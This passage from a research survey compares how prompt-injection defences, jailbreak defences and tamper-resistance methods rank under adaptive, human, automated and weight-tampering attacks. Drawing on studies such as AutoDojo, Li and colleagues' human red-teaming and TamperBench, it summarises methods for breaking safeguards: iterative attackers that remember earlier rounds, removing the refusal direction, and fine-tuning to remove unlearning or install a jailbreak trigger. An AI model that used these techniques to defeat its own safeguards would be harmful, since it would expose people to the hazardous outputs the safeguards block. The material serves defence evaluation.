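A third study, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences on five models. The attacker does not know which defence is running and learns only whether each planted text worked. A language model gets six attempts to improve the text for the attacker. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the defence PIGuard let through none of the fixed injections but 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

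AutoDojo's figure for adaptive attacks covers only newly written attack texts, even when an old one works better, so the worst-case score used here is the higher of its fixed and adaptive figures. On that score, PIGuard drops from joint first to sixth of ten defences on GPT-4o-mini, while the other nine keep nearly the same order. The correlation between the fixed and worst-case rankings is 0.84, and the change seems to come almost entirely from PIGuard.

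PIGuard's failures were mostly in banking tasks, where the adaptive attack succeeded 56.3% of the time against PIGuard and 22.2% against the Protect AI filter. On tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, PIGuard did slightly better than Protect AI, at 15.2% against 22.9%. PIGuard looks for sentences that read like instructions, but text that reads like an ordinary bill can mislead an agent that pays bills from documents. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic, whereas He and colleagues drew a quarter of their adaptive cases from them. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, although they also used different models and attackers.

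The adaptive attack also succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. On GPT-4o-mini, it got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request spelled out the action and all its details. The rate was 54.2% when the request told the agent to do whatever a document said, though on only 24 cases. PIGuard's weakness also depends on the model it is used with. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time, less often than against Protect AI.

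### Attackers that remember earlier rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against one another in 21 scenarios, with each model playing both attacker and defender. The models had no added defence, so they relied mostly on their training to resist attacks. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

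After one round, attacks had succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini. Rates this close to 0%, like rates close to 100%, don't show which model is more robust. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. Gemini was clearly the weakest by then, but the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

The extra attempts alone do not explain the rise. In a separate test on three scenarios, all attackers had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those who could not see them succeeded in none.

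Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses that the overall ranking doesn't show. With Opus as the attacker and 60 contests per model, Opus gave away a secret password in 38 contests and Gemini in 12. In a scenario where the attacker forged a change to a reviewer's score, the forgery fooled Gemini 47 times but never fooled Opus. Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the 21 scenarios agreed in their rankings of the three models. Kendall's W was 0.21, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

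They also replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged. These worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A fixed attack set collected from one model can therefore make another look safer than it is, by an amount that depends on which model the attacks were developed on. Like other comparisons of whole commercial models, this one does not show which part of the training made the difference.

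### The objection that unlimited attackers defeat everything

If an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing beats every defence, the test doesn't help a developer choose one. Ma and colleagues make a milder version of this complaint. They say the results of Nasr and colleagues show whether a defence can be broken in principle, with help from human experts and the defence's internal scores, but that testing against realistic attackers requires a method that takes fewer resources and is easier to repeat.

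Nasr and colleagues reply that they were asking whether each defence is effective, which is a separate question from how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume an attacker with ample computing, so that a result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources. Under this assumption, a defence can still count as effective if breaking it would take more computing than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

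Their attackers also had limited resources. The search attack was allowed 800 queries per scenario, and for every combination of model and defence, half of the successful searches needed 110 or fewer.

Some defences do hold up. CaMeL, which controls where the information in an agent's actions may come from, let through at most 1.8% of attacks on each of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this type because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest defences relying on the model's own judgement failed after 247 to 277 rounds, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Strong attacks evidently still reveal differences between some kinds of defence. However, the protection can make an agent much less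 useful. When nobody was attacking, GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of its users' tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without it.

The objection is stronger for safety training methods. The reply gives a good reason not to rely on MetaSecAlign alone, but attack success rates of 96% and 100% do little to help a developer choose between it and plain Llama 3.3 70B. The two models still differ in the effort an attacker needs, since a successful search took a median of 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against Llama.

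## Human attackers compared with automated attacks

Most of the attackers described so far were programs. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) was the first large test to compare people with programs. It compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. One version had circuit breakers, and another had the targeted form of latent adversarial training. A third had DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start. The fourth was Cygnet, a closed model from the security company Gray Swan that also uses circuit breaking.

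The testers worked through a chat interface, so they saw only finished answers. They could make the conversation as long as they liked within a limit of 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of the harmful answer, a second started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, but two of them, GCG and AutoPrompt, used the model's weights.

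The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. The combined column counts a request as lost if any of the programs succeeded.

| Defence | GCG | Best single program | Programs combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet (programs run by its developers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

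Human attackers succeeded more often than the combined automated attacks, by 19.6 percentage points against DeRTa, 43.4 against circuit breakers and 65.4 against latent adversarial training. The three defences rank in the same order under both kinds of attack, but only the human test clearly separates the top two, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The automated attacks broke circuit breakers on 20 requests and latent adversarial training on 24, a difference that could easily be chance, while people broke them on 124 and 181 requests respectively.

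### The Cygnet reversal

Cygnet did better than circuit breakers against automated attacks but worse against human attackers. The 18.7-point gap against human attackers is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 4.3 standard errors if the two rates are independent.

The automated result is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues did not run the programs on Cygnet, because it is closed, and took the zeros from its developers' paper. The developers may have used a different system prompt, and their figures cover only three of the six programs. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these zeros directly with the human result. If the six programs had broken Cygnet on 21 of the 240 requests, there would be no reversal. But the developers also reported 0% for several other attacks, so a very low rate is plausible.

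Practice may explain part of the human result. In their comments, testers compared Cygnet with earlier models that lapsed into gibberish, as the circuit-breaker model did, so some of them had probably become more skilled by the time they reached Cygnet.

The comments also suggest that the models' behaviour after blocking a request mattered. Once the circuit-breaker model had produced gibberish, testers had to restart or return to an earlier message. Cygnet could refuse and then keep talking sensibly, which gave a patient attacker another chance. Single-message attacks would not reveal this difference. Cygnet's chat site ends a conversation when its circuit breaker triggers, but the testers used a programming interface that let them continue. The 70.4% counts only successes before the circuit breaker triggered, and including later ones raises it to 77.5%.

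### Less access and more success

GCG used the weights of the circuit-breaker model and succeeded on 2.9% of requests, while people using a chat window succeeded on 51.7%. An attacker with the weights could also chat with the model, so GCG fails the consistency check by a wide margin.

The testers made up for their lack of access by reading each answer, working out what had set off the defence and changing their approach. One found that a tactic that had often worked against Cygnet was nearly useless against latent adversarial training, and came up with another. But adapting can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR also revises its prompt after each refusal and succeeded on only 5.4% of requests against circuit breakers.

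Being able to send several messages probably accounts for much of the rest of the human attackers' advantage, since 91.6% of their successful attacks took more than one message. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from human ingenuity and how much from the extra messages. Separating the two would require testing people limited to one message, or automated attacks allowed several.

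Subject knowledge can also matter. Li and colleagues tested a model trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge. Their testers had no technical training in the subject and struggled to break the model in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit on each question and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers then beat the six programs combined by 25.6 points.

### Time to success

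A success rate is the same whether successful attacks take two minutes or 29, so Li and colleagues reported the average time that a successful attack took. The last column below is a rough calculation from their figures that counts every failed attack as 30 minutes.

| Defence | Success rate | Mean time per success | Mean with failures at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
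| Cygnet | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes | 20.5 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes | 20.4 minutes |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes | 14.7 minutes |

Latent adversarial training has the longest mean time per successful attack, and circuit breakers rank third. This average leaves out the requests that nobody broke, so a defence that stops all but the easiest attacks will have a short mean time. Counting each failure as taking the full time limit puts circuit breakers back in first place, but only 1.3 minutes separate the top three. This calculation understates the effort spent on requests that more than one person attempted.

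Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients outlive a study, and they use survival analysis to deal with it. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the method to jailbreaks, counting the strategies an attacker tries instead of minutes. Let *S* be the number of the first strategy that works, or infinity if none does. The survival curve is

Sur(*s*) = Pr(*S* > *s*)

and the discovery curve, 1 − Sur(*s*), gives the chance that the attacker has succeeded by strategy *s*. The area under the discovery curve, up to the attacker's budget, is larger when jailbreaks come earlier. It can separate two models that have the same success rate at the end of the budget.

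Measuring how long attackers take to break a model is most useful when they eventually break nearly every model. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, describes the company's first public contest, in 2024. Contestants broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever attackers could usually break them within about a day. A test that recorded only whether each model was broken within a full day would have scored these models much the same.

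The time an attack takes is hard to measure well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the testers themselves reported how long each attack took to develop. These reports are hard to check, and an hour of an expert's time is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's.

### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who wrote prompt injections for tasks from AgentDojo. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the researchers' automated search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded in each of these scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries.

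The 100% figure combines the efforts of up to several hundred people per scenario, whereas the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would improve the search considerably. Their result is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks a single automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats the search.

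The contest is less useful for ranking defences. It tested five, each on a different task, with an undefended version of that task for comparison. Adding the PromptGuard filter raised the share of successful submissions in five of six model settings, from 9.3% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have helped attackers. More likely, people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it because the contest rewarded short attacks. MELON was the only defence that lowered the rate in most settings (five of six).

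*IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a better-controlled test because it compares the same model before and after training. In this test, 127 paid testers attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version further trained to prioritize its developer's instructions over conflicting ones. Their success rate was 36.2% against the original and 11.7% against the retrained model, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. The tasks came from the dataset built for this training, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

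### Whether contests and automated tests rank models alike

Public contests now rank commercial models by how often people break them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one held in March and April 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that contestants broke every agent, so the ranking depends on the success rate per attempt. Anthropic's Claude models did best. OpenAI's o3 entered late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, perhaps because contestants had already practised on the other models.

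The results of a later contest can be partly checked against an automated test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations could not influence the attackers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

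The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful human attacks unchanged against all the models, as a fixed attack set. Opus was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. The ranking stayed broadly the same, but Gemini was no longer last. Its rate was 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, although human attackers had found Gemini the easiest to break by a wide margin.

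The replay results depend heavily on which model the stored attacks came from. Attacks that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but attacks that had broken Qwen never worked on Opus. Most of the stored attacks came from the weaker models, so the set was an easy test for the stronger ones.

MetaSecAlign, also in the contest, was one of a group of open models that were generally less robust than Claude and GPT. This is consistent with its good results in automated tests, because researchers compared it there with other defences on the same or similar small models. The contest did not include its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the effect of the training on its contest result is unknown.

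Timm, Struppek and colleagues found closer agreement in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). They assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, either at random or with an expert choosing the combinations, and tested four models on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The table counts "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area.

| Model | 1,000 random combinations | 500 expert combinations |
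|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts found far more jailbreaks, but the order of the models did not change. Across five subject areas for Grok and Gemini, success rates under the two approaches had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. This agreement is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because both approaches used the same building blocks and neither adapted to the model's answers. The test also cannot rank Claude against GPT, because neither approach found a jailbreak for either model.

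Newer contests still show large differences between models. In November 2026, attackers' success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan also runs automated benchmarks, but these reuse attacks from its contests, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

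### Whether AI attackers have caught up

Automated attacks have outperformed people on some tasks. Against circuit breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every request, while Li and colleagues' human testers succeeded on 51.7%. However, the automated attack had far more attempts and had access to output probabilities.

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It was trained alongside a group of defenders. The attacker earned a reward for breaking a defender, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, the paper reports success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

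That gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Contestants could choose which scenarios to attack, so some scenarios received little effort, while GPT-Red worked on each one and could test its drafts on the target. Even so, GPT-5.5 without special attacker training roughly matched the human rate when it wrote a single attack that it could not test. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

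Companies still pay human attackers. In October 2026, Kahn reported on a new Gray Swan contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Fredrikson told him that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

Stored human attacks are already too weak to test some new models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked, whereas GPT-Red succeeded just under 4% of the time. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so a comparison using only GPT-Red could favour GPT-5.6 over other companies' models, much as testing with GCG favoured R2D2.

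## Rankings when the attacker can change the model

Tampering attacks, which change the model itself, are a realistic threat to any open-weight model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that a developer can't control who uses such a model or screen its inputs and outputs, because users run it on their own machines. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights would have the same freedom. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom, because the company can inspect and reject the examples they upload. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes cases where the attacker never trains the victim's model, such as publishing a corrupted add-on for other people to install.

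### Eight ways to remove hazardous knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, attacked the same models with both prompts and tampering. Five of their 11 attacks change only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and a handwritten text. The other six disturb the embeddings, disturb a hidden layer, delete the least important weights, or fine-tune the model in one of three ways. (Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack appears earlier as a white-box attack, but Che and colleagues count it as tampering.)

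Most of the models had gone through unlearning, which is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, whereas a model trained to refuse may still know the answer. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25, and lower accuracy is better for the defender. The last column scores ordinary conversation from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

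| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
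| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

ELM, which trains a model to imitate someone without the knowledge being removed, ranks best with no attack and worst after tampering, when it does no better than the original model. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, rises from fifth place with no attack to first after tampering. But the TAR model can barely hold a conversation, so its low accuracy may partly reflect general damage to its abilities.

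The Spearman rank correlation between the order with no attack and the order after tampering is −0.57. The correlation between the order under the best prompt attack and the order after tampering is −0.15, or −0.21 without TAR and GradDiff, the two models that lost their fluency. These correlations are this report's own calculations, with tied methods given the average of their ranks.

Eight methods are too few for firm conclusions. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a coefficient above about 0.74 or below about −0.74. Five of the eight accuracies after tampering lie between 0.64 and 0.67, so the order in the middle of the list means little. There is no sign in the data that a method's rank under prompts carries over to tampering, but there is too little evidence to conclude that the ranking reverses.

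RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text, and RMU with latent adversarial training keep the same order in all three columns. Adding latent adversarial training raised accuracy on the hazardous questions in each column.

Most of these tampering attacks took little compute. Che and colleagues say that none of their fine-tuning runs took more than 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some with 50. GCG, by comparison, evaluated the model up to 25,600 times. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The model could hardly have relearned the hazardous material from so little harmless text, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

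### Whether tampering predicts prompt attacks

These correlations seem to conflict with another of Che and colleagues' findings, that the success of tampering attacks can predict the success of prompt attacks. They tested for this relationship in 65 models, which were eight checkpoints from each method's training and one public TAR model.

Part of the explanation is that the tampering attacks that predicted success under prompts were the milder ones, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning on biology papers did the most damage, so it probably accounts for most of the tampering column above, but its results followed a different pattern from those of the other attacks.

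The table gives the accuracy reached after an attack, but Che and colleagues also correlated the rise in accuracy. Ranking the eight methods by this rise changes the correlation between the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack from −0.15 to +0.33. ELM has the largest rise under both attacks. Neither coefficient is distinguishable from zero, but even the sign depends on the measure. The accuracy reached matters more to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, because it shows how accurate a model the attacker ends up with.

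The 65 models also varied much more than the eight in the table. They included checkpoints from early in training, when little unlearning had happened. The researchers gave less weight to models that had lost their general abilities. A relationship that holds across a varied group can disappear when only the best checkpoint of each method is compared.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. This could help developers of closed models estimate the risk from prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. But an upper estimate does not show how the methods rank. Tampering brought every method other than TAR to between 0.57 and 0.71, including some that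 prompts had hardly affected.

For refusal, Che and colleagues ran the same 11 attacks on nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, including versions with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, DeRTa and TAR, and the ninth was trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning did better than the best prompt attack on every version except the compliant one. They found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five prompt attacks, which is unsurprising with nine models. Tampering results did correlate well with those of Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several messages. It is therefore still unclear whether a refusal method's rank under prompt attacks predicts its rank under tampering.

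### Claims of durability

TAR's first place after tampering may depend on how little training the attackers did. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested a public TAR model with attacks of 1,000 steps. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and a third raised accuracy on the biology questions only to about 45%. The retest used the developers' software and settings but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The developers' figures fell within the range of results, but the most successful run of every attack raised accuracy above 60%.

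That is close to the accuracy of the other unlearning methods after tampering in Che and colleagues' table. The two groups may have attacked different TAR models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, TAR's 21-point lead over the runner-up would probably shrink a lot if the attackers had more time.

RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful material towards random noise, had a similar problem. Its developers reported that a RepNoise version of Llama 2 7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented the examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst runs at two of the three training speeds left the model about as harmful as ordinary Llama 2 after the same attack.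 Replacing the developers' training program with a widely used one made the attacks succeed more consistently.

Qi and colleagues also studied how TAR resists fine-tuning. TAR seemed to make the first few training steps unstable, so that the attacker's own training damaged the model. They designed an attack that kept those steps stable, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. The attack was adaptive in the strict sense and needed no extra access.

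An attacker could get around an earlier version of TAR without changing the model. The model did no better than guessing on questions in the standard test format, but got more than 45% right when researchers asked the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. The later version no longer had this weakness, but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

The original evaluation of TAR covered 28 attacks and reported the average result. Two of the attacks used LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and both broke the defence. They counted for only 7% of the average, although any attacker could have chosen them.

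Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. A company that inspects the data customers upload to its fine-tuning service might see nothing wrong with such examples.

### A reversal between two refusal methods

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a clear rank reversal between TAR and SEAM, two methods meant to make refusal survive fine-tuning. They applied both to the same Llama 3.1 8B model with the same training data, so their comparison comes closer than most to isolating the training method.

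TAR extends adversarial training from the input to the weights. Let *a* be a simulated fine-tuning attack and *a*(θ) the weights after it. The training solves

min over θ of E[*L*(*a*(θ))] + λ*R*(θ)

Here E is the average over simulated attacks, *L* measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, *R* measures how much ordinary behaviour has changed, and λ sets the balance between the two. SEAM instead trains the model until the change in weights that would make it better at harmful answers points in the opposite direction from the change that would make it better at ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on harmful examples should then ruin the model for everything else.

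Kuo and colleagues attacked both without fine-tuning. They edited the weights of one layer at a time to remove the refusal direction, trying 96 variants per model, and counted an attack as successful if any variant produced a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of requests.

| Requests and attack | Original model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no attack | 13% | 2% | 5% |
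| BeaverTails, edited weights | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| AdvBench, no attack | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| AdvBench, edited weights | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| HarmBench, no attack | 7% | 1% | 29% |
| HarmBench, edited weights | 97% | 93% | 33% |

SEAM does better than TAR on all three sets without an attack, and it keeps its lead when the attacker only writes the opening words of the model's answer. The ranking reverses on all three sets once the attacker has edited the weights. SEAM probably collapses there because it punishes training on harmful examples, and this attacker does no training.

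Some of TAR's figures are uncertain because Kuo and colleagues give different success rates elsewhere in the paper, 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, for what they describe as the same full search. TAR still beats SEAM at those rates, but by much less on HarmBench. On both benchmarks, SEAM was still slightly ahead when the attacker tried 20 randomly chosen variants, and the ranking reversed only when the attacker tried more.

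In a second experiment, the ranking reversed between two kinds of tampering. Kuo and colleagues developed ART, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails.

| Further training | Attacker fine-tunes | Attacker removes the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
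| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR is better against fine-tuning, and ART is better against removal of the refusal direction. Even with 100 requests per rate, these gaps would be about 4 and 3 standard errors. Both attackers can change the weights however they like, so the ranking depends on which change they choose. Each method does best against the attack used in its training, as R2D2 did against GCG. Similarly, in experiments from Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning, a defence built for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks from another.

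The two experiments also differ on how strong TAR is. Removing the refusal direction from the TAR model succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in the first experiment and 83% in the second, which used a different set-up. TAR resisted the attack better than SEAM in both (SEAM's rate in the second was 98%), but a developer could not rely on either TAR figure alone.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal activity, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

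### Harm and usefulness after tampering

Tampering can leave a model willing to answer but unable to give useful help, so *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the model keeps most of its abilities. It tests nine attacks on 21 open models, with 40 settings for nearly every pair of attack and model. For each pair, it uses the setting that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

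Without the limit, the results can be misleading. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would score about 10%. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers would probably have had little practical use.

Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. For 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack was fine-tuning the model to comply whenever a particular jailbreak phrase appears.

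Five of the models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The worst-case harm score was 0.88 for the undefended model, 0.87 for CRL (a method that extends circuit breakers) and 0.76 for TAR. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The versions with CRL, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and ReFAT refused about 9% to 13%.

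TAR therefore ranks first, and the other four are hard to tell apart from each other or from no defence. Human attackers had broken the model with latent adversarial training much more often than the one with circuit breakers. Once the attacker can retrain the model, both defences fail so often that this difference is no longer visible, but their order does not reverse.

CRL's ranking differs between versions of *TamperBench*. The abstract of an earlier version describes CRL, under the name Triplet, as often the most robust defence and the one that best preserved the model's abilities. In the later version, its average harm score under malicious attacks is 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. When the attacker fine-tuned on harmless text, CRL scored 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL also helps against adversarial prompts, since adding it to Llama 3.1 8B cut GCG's success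 rate from 15% to 5%. A developer who tested CRL only with GCG would see this threefold improvement but miss that CRL gives almost no protection once an attacker can retrain the model.

TAR's lead comes with a large loss of ability. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from not answering in the requested format, but the model still scored only 24% under more lenient grading. Kuo and colleagues' TAR model scored 47.4% on an easier version of the test, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. Che and colleagues' TAR model was barely fluent. In all three studies, TAR came first after tampering but left the model much less capable than the original.

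*TamperBench* limits how much an attacker can damage a model, but it measures that damage against the same model before tampering. A defence can therefore badly damage the model beforehand without lowering its robustness score. Any ranking of TAR against milder methods needs both the robustness score and the defended model's performance before tampering.

A weak model can look resistant for the same reason. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8B version. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, slightly lowered harm scores after tampering for Qwen3 and slightly raised them for Llama 3, mainly because the Llama assistants gave better answers once they complied.

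The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four of the defences, including CRL, changed the average harm score by at most 0.04 on the two post-trained models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, and attackers could still get harmful answers from those models. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

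The defences did differ against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster reduced the harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Under the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment scored at least 0.82. The weaker attacker resembles a customer of a fine-tuning service who hides a few harmful examples among harmless ones. A company that runs such a service might therefore have good reason to prefer one of these methods, but a developer about to release the weights would have almost no reason to.

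## How judges, sample sizes and attack budgets alter a ranking

When two methods swap ranks between a naive attacker and an informed one, the attacker's knowledge may not be the reason. The informed attacker often also gets more tries, and researchers often test it on fewer requests because the attack takes more resources. A stronger attack can also change how a model words its answers, which can change how often the judge misgrades them. Any one of these differences can change the ranking.

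### One set of answers, three rankings

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models and scored the answers in three ways. The main measure counted answers that a language model, Phi-4, labelled harmful or partly harmful. A stricter measure counted only those it labelled harmful. The third was a simple rule that counted any answer of at least 50 characters without a phrase from a list of typical refusals. The table gives attack success rates, with ranks in brackets (1 is the most robust).

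| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% (1) | 1.6% (4) | 16.8% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% (2) | 0.4% (1) | 40.8% (7) |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0% (3) | 2.8% (6) | 11.2% (1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% (4) | 2.0% (5) | 18.4% (3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2% (5) | 1.2% (2=) | 22.4% (4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% (6) | 1.2% (2=) | 39.6% (5=) |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% (7) | 8.8% (7) | 39.6% (5=) |

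Llama 3.1 ranks second, first or last depending on the column, although the attacker, prompts and answers are the same in all three. The Spearman correlation is 0.38 between the first and third rankings and −0.50 between the second and third. The middle column rests on very few answers. Llama 3.1 gave one harmful answer and Phi-4 gave seven, so only Mistral's last place is secure.

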